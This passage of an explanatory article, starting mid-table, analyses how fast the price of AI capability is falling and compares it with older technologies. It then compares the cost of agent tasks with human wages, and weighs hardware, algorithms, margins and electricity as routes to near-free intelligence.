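|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household electricity | 1892–1973 | 1.05x | 14 years | 94 years |
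| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16x | 4.7 years | 31 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51x | 20 months | 11 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84x | 14 months | 7.6 years |
| AI at a fixed test score | 2023–2026 | 13x | 3 months | 1.8 years |

The study describes AI as getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as electricity. These multiples are ratios between the logarithms of the price declines. The logarithm of 13 (for AI) is about four times the logarithm of 1.84 (for DNA sequencing), so the price of AI halves about four times in the time it takes the price of sequencing to halve once.

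The comparison isn't quite fair to the older technologies. A kilowatt-hour was much the same in 1973 as in 1892, whereas the "price of thought" averages over several changing services, a difference Emberson and Roodman acknowledge. The electricity average also covers 81 years, which smooths out any bursts, while the AI series covers only three years of a boom. Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their figures as exact, because the record is short and there are several reasonable ways to take the average. They still consider it indisputable that prices have fallen very fast. That seems right, since 13-fold a year would have to be a huge overestimate for the true rate to be as low as that for DNA sequencing.

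### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and try to separate its causes. They took token prices from Internet Archive snapshots of the website Artificial Analysis, saved between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price from any provider by the number of tokens the model used when Epoch AI tested it. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models.

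Instead of following one score at a time, they fit a single equation to each test:

log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time) + error

The coefficient β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. The score enters as a logit, ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)), where *Y* is the fraction of right answers. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The main estimates exclude every model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since a buyer who cared only about score and price would ignore it.

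| Test | Yearly fall, all licences | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, open-weight only | Open-weight fall after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x–11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7x | 5.3x–25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x | 0.7x–32x | too few models | too few models |

SWE-bench Verified tests models on software engineering, so it is the closest of the three to paid work, but it has the weakest evidence. The main estimate uses only 13 prices. Its interval includes factors below 1, which mean a rising price, so it is compatible with no improvement.

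The last two columns show how Gundlach and colleagues isolate the effect of algorithms. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. Part of that fall came from chips, which were getting cheaper by an estimated 30% a year for the same performance. To remove this effect, the researchers divide the open-weight figure by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which leaves a fall of roughly 3-fold a year. They call this algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and *distillation*, which is training a small model to imitate a large one.

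For GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold fall in price is the product of factors of about 1.4 from hardware, 3.2 from algorithms and 1.15 from competition. The same calculation for the mathematics test gives competition a factor of 2.5. The competition figures deserve little weight, because each is the ratio of two uncertain estimates. The 3-fold figure for algorithms is also uncertain, with 90% intervals running from about 1.5 to 7 or 8, and it would be too high if the firms that host open-weight models also cut their margins during the period.

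The hardware adjustment holds up better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing by 1.49 instead of 1.43 still leaves a factor of about 3 for algorithms. At that rate, hardware plays only a small part in the fall in price. If better chips were the only source of savings, a hundredfold fall would take more than eleven years instead of about two.

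### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding a much slower price decline than the 2025 Epoch AI study. They measure the price of running a whole test, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the first rapid price cuts after ChatGPT. They also have almost ten times as many models per test, so a single model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash is less likely to determine the trend.

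The first reason can't explain the remaining gap with Emberson and Roodman, who also price whole tests. But that gap is not very large. The interval around the 11.7-fold fall for competition mathematics includes the 16- to 19-fold fall that Emberson and Roodman report for mathematics generally. The true interval is probably wider, because the regression treats several prices for the same model as independent observations. The two studies also cover different tests and dates, and average over different sets of scores. The figures of 5, 10 and 13 should therefore not be read as competing estimates of one constant.

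Both estimates are for a buyer who always switches to the best deal. When Gundlach and colleagues include the models that such a buyer would skip, the estimated price drop shrinks to 3.8-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, 7-fold for mathematics and 1.6-fold for software. They are reluctant to call this slower progress, since developers also build models for speed or for abilities these tests don't measure. Real customers don't switch every few weeks, so they won't get the full savings, as Emberson and Roodman accept.

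### The fall slows as an ability gets older

The price decline averages 47% a quarter, but it slows from 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter (about 4.7-fold a year) two years later. The last two rates are averages across all five tests, three of which show the slowing.

Gundlach and colleagues found something similar when they grouped models by score on GPQA Diamond. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Models mostly reached the high scores recently and the low scores earlier, so this is probably the same pattern, though harder questions might also leave more room for savings.

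The slowing affects forecasts more than the choice between a 10-fold and a 13-fold annual decline. A constant 13-fold annual decline would make a fixed ability about 370,000 times cheaper after five years. If the quarterly rate of decline instead fell evenly from 66% to 32% over the first two years and then stayed there, it would be about 26,000 times cheaper. After ten years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Even the second forecast assumes that the decline stops slowing at 32%, which nobody can check with data only since 2023.

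The price of an ability falls more slowly the longer the ability has been on sale, regardless of the calendar year. A forecast for an ability that has been on sale for two years should therefore use something near the lower rate. No system can yet do a whole profession, so the price of one might well fall steeply at first after it arrives. The newest and best models can keep getting more expensive to run even while a fixed-score index falls, because the index only tracks abilities that have already been achieved.

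There is also a technical reason to expect a slowdown. In early 2026 Epoch AI argued that models below some number of parameters are probably too small for strong general ability at long tasks, however skilfully developers distil them. If so, developers can't keep lowering the price of that ability just by making models smaller.

### What a cheaper test score is worth

High test scores don't show that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of general capability. Luna's 0.04 cents is the price of answering one science question about as reliably as o3 did. Nobody yet sells an AI that can do a scientist's job, so a price index for that level of performance can't begin.

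The cheap model may also match the expensive one only on the test. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, which Emberson and Roodman call "benchmaxxing", and Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall. This biases the index toward overstating the price decline, because the first model to reach a score is often a large general one, while later, cheaper models need only equal it on the benchmark's questions. Someone who switched from the large model to the small one for ordinary work could lose abilities that the index doesn't measure. Hindustan Times reports that benchmaxxing can't account for the whole decline, which is plausible because the decline is large and appears across mathematics, science and games. But nobody has measured how much of the 13-fold decline it explains.

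Luna's 80% cut shows that a price can fall much further than the savings its seller describes. This can happen when a seller gives up profit or sells at a loss to win customers. The buyer still pays less, but this kind of price cut is weaker evidence about future prices than a fall in cost, because sellers can't keep cutting their margins indefinitely, whereas chips and algorithms can in principle improve year after year.

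A price that falls by a fixed percentage each year never reaches zero. Even if it fell 13-fold every year, it would take about five and a half years to drop to a millionth of its starting level, and it would still be positive. "Nearly free" therefore needs a threshold, such as 1% of the wage for the same work. Suppose an expert paid $50 an hour needs ten minutes to answer a GPQA question. The human price is then about $8.30, and the threshold is about 8 cents. o3 cost 30 cents per question, which is above the threshold, while Luna costs 0.04 cents, about 1/200 of the threshold.

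## What does a whole task cost when AI does it, compared with a person?

Someone who wants a bug fixed pays for a working fix, and the price of tokens is only part of that. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It may use a few thousand tokens or several million, it may fail, and someone usually has to check its work. Suppose each attempt uses *n* tokens at a price of *p* per token, succeeds with probability *q*, and takes a person *h* hours to check at an hourly wage of *w*. The average cost of one success is then

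*C* = (*n* × *p* + *h* × *w*) / *q*

Dividing by *q* accounts for failed attempts, since an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. The checking cost is inside the brackets because a person has to check the failed attempts too.

Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours and costs $100 at $50 an hour. Token prices fall tenfold, and later a newer agent comes out that uses five times as many tokens but fails less often.

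| | Older agent, old token price | Older agent, new token price | Newer agent, new token price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $2.00 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Checking per attempt (12 minutes) | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per success | $24.00 | $20.40 | $13.75 |

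The tenfold cut in the token price alone makes the task only 15% cheaper, because the engineer's checking costs far more than the tokens. Switching to the newer agent as well brings the total saving to 43%, mostly because that agent fails less often. Even without any checking, the cost per success would fall about threefold, from $4.00 to $1.25.

All three versions cost well under the $100 wage, but none is close to the 1% threshold for nearly free work, which is $1 here. A dollar pays for 72 seconds of the engineer's time, so work like this can become nearly free only if people barely check it or if software checks it, for example by running a program's tests.

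The formula also assumes that trying again helps. An agent that has misunderstood a task may well misunderstand it again, and the buyer may prefer to hand the failures to a person. If a person would charge *W* for the task, trying the agent first saves money when *n* × *p* + *h* × *w* is less than *q* × *W*. For the older agent at the old token price, the first amount is $12 and the second is $50, so an agent that succeeds only half the time is still worth trying first if failures do no damage.

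### Why agents use so many tokens

A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent makes a plan, runs a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next, often dozens of times. Each step is another call to the model. An April study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times more tokens than ordinary coding questions and chat (reported in Quartz, 2026).

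The bill doesn't have to rise a thousandfold, because most of an agent's tokens are cheap. At each step the model rereads the record of its earlier steps, and providers charge a much lower "cached" price for text it has already processed. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At the low-effort setting, cached input makes up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the text the model writes makes up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Those shares imply that a written token costs about 50 times as much as a cached one and about 15 times as much as the average token.

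Spending more per attempt can still be the cheaper choice. In the same study, an agent working from the original bug report solved one task in the astronomy library Astropy 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. By the formula, high effort is cheaper overall if each attempt, including checking, costs less than about 2.1 times as much as a low-effort one. More structured descriptions of the same bug also helped, and with them the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. Extra effort made little difference on most of the study's five tasks, because the agent nearly always solved them anyway.

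### The best models cost more to run each year

The price of a fixed test score falls quickly, but the cost of setting a new record has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics or SWE-bench Verified grew 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold if, as in their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but improving the score by 1% takes a hundred times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one.

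The range of 3 to 18 is rough because it is based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other two tests.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much progress goes with higher spending. They measure how fast scores rise over time, then repeat the calculation holding the price of running the test fixed. For GPQA Diamond, the yearly improvement drops by about half, from 1.30 to 0.68 on their logit scale. For mathematics it drops only from 2.6 to 2.2, and for software from 1.10 to 0.89. In mathematics, a model that cost 10 cents to run on the test did about as well as a $1 model had done roughly three months earlier.

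The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 is an extreme case. Running o3-high on it cost about $3,000 a task in late 2024. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher for 52 cents a task, a result verified by ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark. That is a nearly 6,000-fold drop, but the comparison is rough. The ratio holds only if both runs used the same set of puzzles, and the benchmark has both public and semi-private sets. OpenAI was also not yet selling o3, so nobody could check the $3,000 against a list price.

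If a person takes five minutes to solve a puzzle, the human price at $50 an hour is about $4.17. The machine's price would then have fallen from about 700 times the human price to one-eighth of it. This is below wage parity but still more than ten times the threshold for nearly free.

### Has the average price of a finished task fallen?

Record scores and the prices of the cheapest models describe the extremes of the market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tries to measure typical prices, using about 21,000 list prices for some 3,200 models. Zhu combines scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model, then fits an equation much like Gundlach and colleagues', but with a separate term for each month instead of a steady trend. The monthly terms show how the price changes at constant capability. Economists use the same method to track computer prices, because a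 new machine often costs as much as the old one but does more.

Zhu finds that this price, per token, fell by about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. This is much slower than the 5- to 13-fold declines in the price of a fixed test score, probably mainly because Zhu's figure averages over all the models on sale, while the price of a fixed score depends only on the cheapest model that reaches it. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of the decline, and the index did not fall over the last seven months.

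To get a price per task, Zhu multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens it uses on a standard set of tasks. The first version of the paper, dated September 2026, concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens faster than tokens got cheaper. A later version withdraws that conclusion. Its three estimates, converted here from logarithms to percentages, don't even agree on the direction:

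| Method | Months covered | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025–July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month rolling window | September 2025–July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| 13-month rolling window | March 2026–July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The estimates start in different months because a rolling window gives no result until it is full. Zhu had chosen the 13-month window in advance, but it leaves only four months of changes to measure.

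The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. If a developer made a model less wordy during its life, the index would not reflect the change. The task prices also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest way to reach some score, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold yearly fall. Nobody yet knows how the average price of a finished task is changing, and measuring it would require new token counts every month.

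### The hourly cost of an agent and the hourly wage

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) compares the cost of AI agents with that of human software engineers. It uses a chart from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can handle. METR defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of running an agent on a task of that length by the number of hours the person would need. On the same chart, a human engineer costs at best $120 an hour.

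Each agent has a task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, which Ord calls its "sweet spot". Past that point, extra spending adds less and less to the length of task the agent can do, until it hardly helps. The hourly cost therefore depends heavily on how much the buyer spends to get longer tasks done. The last two columns below show double Ord's figures, to allow for the half of attempts that fail.

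| Agent and task | Cost per human hour of work attempted | Cost per hour completed | Share of $120 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, cheapest length | $0.40 | $0.80 | 0.7% |
| Grok 4, close to its limit | $13 | $26 | 22% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $26 | 22% |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 | 200% |
| o3, cheapest length | $40 | $80 | 67% |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks | $350 | $700 | 583% |

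Grok 4 was already under the 1% threshold at its best task length, excluding the cost of checking its work. On tasks at the limit of their ability, GPT-5 and o3 cost more than the engineer.

Ord doubts the OpenAI figures because METR appeared to have estimated those prices from the cost of an older model, o1. He thinks the true costs could be several times lower. His data also cover only a few models, none newer than 2025. If the price of the same performance has since fallen 5- to 10-fold, two-hour tasks of the kind GPT-5 could do would now cost $24 to $48 per completed hour, well under the wage. The pattern matters more than the exact prices. Agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord treats as moderate evidence that the newest abilities first appear at prices few buyers would pay.

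*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model from the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why long tasks might be so expensive. It builds on another of Ord's ideas, that an agent has a *half-life*. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour of a task, its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is 2^(−*t*/*H*), where *H* is the length it completes half the time. The expected number of attempts is therefore 2^(*t*/*H*), which grows exponentially, while a person's bill only grows in proportion to *t*. If each hour of work costs *c* for the agent and *w* for the person, the agent is cheaper up to a length of

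*t* = *H* × log₂(*w* / *c*)

If an agent has a half-life of two hours and costs $5 an hour, and a person costs $50 an hour, the limit is 6.6 hours. Either cutting the agent's price tenfold or doubling its half-life raises the limit to 13.3 hours. The post concludes that cheaper agents alone can't move the limit much, so reliability is what matters. That seems too strong, since prices can fall tenfold in a year or two. But each further tenfold cut adds only 6.6 hours, while each doubling of the half-life doubles the limit.

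The model also assumes that a failed agent starts again from the beginning. On an eight-hour task, an agent with a two-hour half-life would need 16 attempts on average, or 128 hours of work. If the buyer splits the task into four two-hour parts and checks each one, each part needs two attempts on average and the total falls to 16 hours, an eighth as much. But someone has to be able to divide the task and judge whether each part was done well.

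### Do long chains of reasoning make AI expensive for good?

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much these costs will matter. Ord argues that much recent progress comes from letting models write more before they answer, and that buyers pay for the extra text every time they use the model.

Ord thinks more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward it for success, is a poor substitute for more inference. His estimate, as Epoch AI explains it, comes from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. In one chart, a hundredfold increase in inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to about 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The second improvement is roughly half as large, so matching the first would take two hundredfold increases, or 10,000 times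 as much training.

Epoch AI doesn't put much weight on the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, there are few data points, and better training methods could change the slope. In one comparison Epoch cites, though at much smaller scales, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computing. OpenAI also had little reason to train efficiently early on, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost.

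Its other objection is that models get better at reaching the same result with less reasoning. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million at its low-effort setting. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Since token use fell more than eightfold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much. The price per token therefore doesn't show, on its own, how much the cost of a task has changed.

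Epoch AI illustrates the decline in cost with a hypothetical agent that is the first to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If they fall fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it costs $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that how much the starting price matters depends on what people would charge for the job. If a team of engineers would charge $60,000, the agent already costs less than the team at $50,000.

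Much of the disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI comes from asking different questions. Ord asks what the newest abilities cost, looking at agents that were the best available when they came out, while Epoch AI asks how the price of an ability changes afterwards. Ord accepts that prices fall over time, but expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind what the best ones can do.

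We can roughly estimate that delay using figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Suppose the cost of a record score rises by a factor *a* each year, while the price of any score already reached falls by a factor *f*. A score that the best model first reaches a year from now will take another ln(*a*)/ln(*f*) years to become as cheap as today's record. With *a* = 3 and *f* = 10, that is about six months. With *a* = 18 and *f* = 5, it is about 22 months. If those rates held, AI on a fixed budget would keep improving, but at between 36% and 68% of the speed of the best models, so it would fall further behind them, as Ord expects.

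Epoch AI's argument is more relevant to when human-level work becomes nearly free. What a human engineer can do in a day is a fairly fixed target, and once a machine can do it, the price should fall as it has for other fixed targets. Ord's argument is more relevant to how high that price is at first, and so to how long it will take to become nearly free.

Costs may not fall much for buyers who always want the best model. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of the strongest models, while ordinary users moved to smaller ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Those figures imply that an agent on a frontier model uses roughly ten times as much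 memory as one on an efficient open model, or more. According to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, the consultancy Gartner has forecast that the inference cost of a business process run by agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028. That could happen even as the price of each fixed task falls, if companies give agents longer jobs and stronger models.

### Where the three thresholds stand in late 2026

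AI has not reached AGI under the stronger definition, which covers all cognitive tasks. None of the six models in Epoch AI's November trial met Epoch's standard for an employee, and Altman's claim in July that the singularity has begun doesn't settle whether AI can do a whole job. The case that AGI is already here is stronger under the weaker definition, which covers only "a wide range" of tasks, because the best models match experts on many tests.

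Much of the gap between the two definitions comes from reliability. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR found a lower ratio, about a fifth, in its own early measurements in 2025. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% reliability would therefore have a horizon of two to three hours at 80%. At 99%, the half-life model gives less than nine minutes. A 99% standard is normal for payroll but harsh for a difficult programming project, since people fail at long tasks too.

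AI now costs less than a human wage for many short, self-contained tasks, including routine programming that takes a person less than an hour, science test questions, and visual puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1. The evidence is best for software, because METR has timed people and agents on the same tasks. It is much weaker for jobs such as management or laboratory research, where nobody has comparable figures. By Ord's figures, long projects at the edge of what agents can do cost close to the human wage or more, and the newest agents may only have moved that edge to longer projects.

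Much less work is nearly free. Science test questions qualify easily at GPT-5.6 Luna's price, and so do short coding tasks of the length at which an agent is cheapest, if automatic tests can confirm the result. If a person has to read the output, then even with free tokens, an hour's worth of work costs less than 1% of the wage only if the reading takes less than 36 seconds.

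## What could push the price of intelligence towards zero?

The price of an hour of AI work depends on how many arithmetic operations the work needs, what each operation costs, and how much profit the seller adds:

*P* = *N* × *c* + *M*

Here *P* is the price of as much work as a person does in an hour, *N* is the number of operations, *c* is the cost of one operation and *M* is the seller's margin.

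Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's output gives rough values for *N* and *c*. If 480,000 H100 chips do the work of 7 million people, an hour of human work takes about a fifth of an hour on one chip. At the H100's top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that is 0.74 quintillion operations (a quintillion is 10^18). In mid-October, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That is 76 cents per quintillion operations, so *N* × *c* is about 56 cents. At the $2 rent assumed earlier, it was 41 cents. The higher rent raises the cost from just under 1% of a $50 hourly wage to just over 1%.

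Gains in *N* and *c* multiply, so halving both cuts the cost to a quarter.

### Better algorithms and smaller models

A language model does roughly two operations per parameter (a number it learned in training) for each token it processes, so halving the parameters halves the arithmetic. Developers can also build a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, or train a model to reach its answer in fewer tokens.

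Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computing needed to *train* a model to a given ability, not by *N*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that this requirement falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest a rough conversion, in which the computing needed to run a model grows with its number of parameters, which grows with the square root of the computing used to train it. A 10-fold reduction in training computing would then be a 3.2-fold reduction in running computing, and the interval would become 1.4-fold to 7-fold.

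This is very close to the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures rely on benchmark scores, and the conversion can be badly wrong. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computing. By the square-root rule, it should need nearly six times less computing to run, but it had only 40% fewer parameters, which reduces the computing by a factor of about 1.7.

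### Cheaper chips

Each operation costs less when chips do more arithmetic per dollar. The 49% yearly gain in AI chip performance per dollar was uneven. Epoch AI finds almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Engineers can also save energy by using less precise numbers. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the energy for a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication needs about a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Going below 4 bits saves little more.

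NVIDIA (2025) reported that its Blackwell hardware delivered ten times the throughput per megawatt of the previous generation on a benchmark of running AI models. At the rate Rahman (2024) finds in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a tenfold gain would take almost seven years. Nvidia's figure is a seller's claim about one kind of work, and the energy saved is only a small part of the cost of a chip-hour.

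An early version of the price argument relied on hardware alone. Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement* summarises a session at a 2009 AGI conference, whose conclusion was that a human-level AI costing $1 million in 2020 would cost $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040. That requires computing per dollar to double every year. If it grew 49% a year, each thousandfold fall in price would take about 17 years instead of ten, and the price would reach $1 around 2055.

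A better chip doesn't always cost buyers less per operation. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of one Blackwell workstation chip, the RTX PRO 6000, rose from about $8,565 at launch in March 2025 to $16,000, partly because memory is scarce. That almost halved its performance per dollar. Faster chips also need better software to keep them busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that engineers do a great deal of work just to stop the share of a chip's capacity in use from falling. If that work stalled, the real cost of an operation would fall more slowly than the chip's specifications suggest.

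### Copying a trained model

A trained model is a file of numbers. With a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the file is a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Another copy of the model is ready to work as soon as the file has loaded onto another set of chips, whereas a human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Copying therefore removes the cost of training another worker, but it leaves *N* × *c* unchanged because each copy still needs chips to run.

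The developer has to recover its fixed costs from everyone who uses the model. If it spends *F* on development and sells *H* hours of work, it has to recover *F*/*H* from each hour, which is part of the margin *M* in the formula. *F* is much larger than the cost of the final training run, because developers also pay for experiments and abandoned models. Epoch AI finds that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

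Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and does the work of 7 million people, eight hours a day, for one year. That is about 20 billion hours of work, so recovering the development cost adds 49 cents to the price of each hour, nearly as much as the chips cost. With a hundred times as much use, it would add half a cent. Even if copying a model costs nothing, then, intelligence becomes nearly free only if people use an enormous amount of it.

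Developers also keep replacing their models with more expensive ones. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. The hours of work sold have to grow just as fast to keep the fixed cost per hour steady, and a developer that retires a model after six months instead of a year has half as long to recover its cost. This is mostly a problem at the frontier, because once someone has published a model that can do a fixed job, other companies can run it without paying any of its development cost.

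### Competition and open-weight models

Competition between hosting companies should keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues say open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, so a developer may not be able to charge a premium for a new ability for long. They also found that the price of closed models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond dropped suddenly, with no matching drop among open-weight models. They took this as a hint that competition rather than better technology had lowered the price.

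If a seller's margin is a share *s* of the price, removing it multiplies the price by 1 − *s*. A seller who keeps half of what the customer pays can therefore halve the price, but only once.

There is a larger margin inside *c*, because the rent for a chip includes the chipmaker's profit. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If Nvidia sold its chips at the cost of production, its prices would fall about fourfold. It couldn't do so for long, because its gross margin also has to pay for designing the next chip, but a strong competitor could force it to give up a good part of that margin.

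This mechanism would weaken if open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, which cost them a lot to train and which others can host without paying them. Models already published would still limit what anyone can charge for the same abilities, but sellers of newer abilities would have more freedom to set prices. A chip shortage would also weaken competition, because a host with no spare chips can't take a rival's customers.

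### How much of the price is electricity?

The human brain shows that human-level thinking is physically possible on very little energy. The brain is commonly estimated to use 20 watts, or 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour. At $0.10 a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs $0.002, a fifth of a cent. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain at about 10 watts, which would halve the cost. A person's food and wages cost vastly more than this electricity.

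An H100 draws 700 watts, and a data centre also needs power for other electronics, networking and cooling. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include these, which gives 1.75 kilowatts per chip. The table compares the cost of that electricity with the rent for the chip.

| One hour of | Power | Electricity at $0.10/kWh | Share of the $2.74 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 20 W | $0.002 | n/a |
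| An H100 alone | 700 W | $0.07 | 2.6% |
| An H100 with its share of the data centre | 1,750 W | $0.175 | 6.4% |

Electricity therefore accounts for about 6% of the rent. Advertised rents are higher, with a median of $3.53 in the EconoTimes article, which would make electricity's share about 5%.

Electricity probably makes up no larger a share of the rental price for chips newer than the H100, which went on sale in 2022. The Blackwell B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September, according to the Korean-language article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). For electricity to be even a tenth of that price, each B200, including its share of the building's power use, would have to draw 6.75 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as an H100.

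A calculation based on costs instead of rents gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American AI data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, cooling and other overheads add 14% to power use, and the equipment runs at 71% of capacity. The electricity bill is then about $590 million, or 7% of the total. Most of the rest pays for servers, networking and buildings, including the cost of the money tied up in them.

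### Altman's argument that the price will approach that of electricity

Altman argues in *The Gentle Singularity* that these other costs can mostly disappear. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. The robots would then run the whole supply chain, from mining and refining to trucking and manufacturing, and use it to build more robots, chip factories and data centres. As data centre production became automated, he writes, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity."

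The economic logic is sound as far as it goes. A chip contains only a small amount of raw material, and much of its price pays for skilled work at every stage, for the machines that other skilled people built, and for profit. If machines did all that work and competition removed the profit, what remained would be energy, materials and land. Altman's conclusion depends on several developments, however:

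- Robots have to do physical work along the whole supply chain. In June 2025, Altman thought robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, and that robots able to build other robots weren't "that far off". These are forecasts.
- Machines have to make the chips, and also the equipment in chip factories. Altman includes the factories in his loop without explaining how robots would learn to build them. Automating most of the process may not be enough, since one stage that still needs scarce specialists can hold up the rest.
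- Capital has to be cheap, because owners pay for data centres years before they recover the money. In Epoch AI's model, $100 of servers costs $24 a year. Paying for them over five years at no interest would still cost $20 a year, so cheap capital helps much less than cheap servers would.
- Owners have to pass the savings on to customers, which needs competition at every stage.

Nobody has demonstrated the robot supply chain, and everything else in the argument depends on it. Costs also depend on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Rapid progress in chips can make working equipment obsolete sooner, partly offsetting any fall in the cost of ownership.

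Even complete success would make a chip-hour only about 15 times cheaper if electricity, the one remaining cost, is 6% to 7% of the current total. The price of a fixed test score falls by roughly that much in one year at 13-fold a year, but chip progress at 49% a year would take almost seven years to match it. The price of an hour of GPT-5's work would fall from 56 cents to 3.6 cents, far below the 50-cent threshold. At the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, where GPT-5 does the work of only 400,000 people, it would fall from almost $10 to 63 cents, slightly above the threshold.

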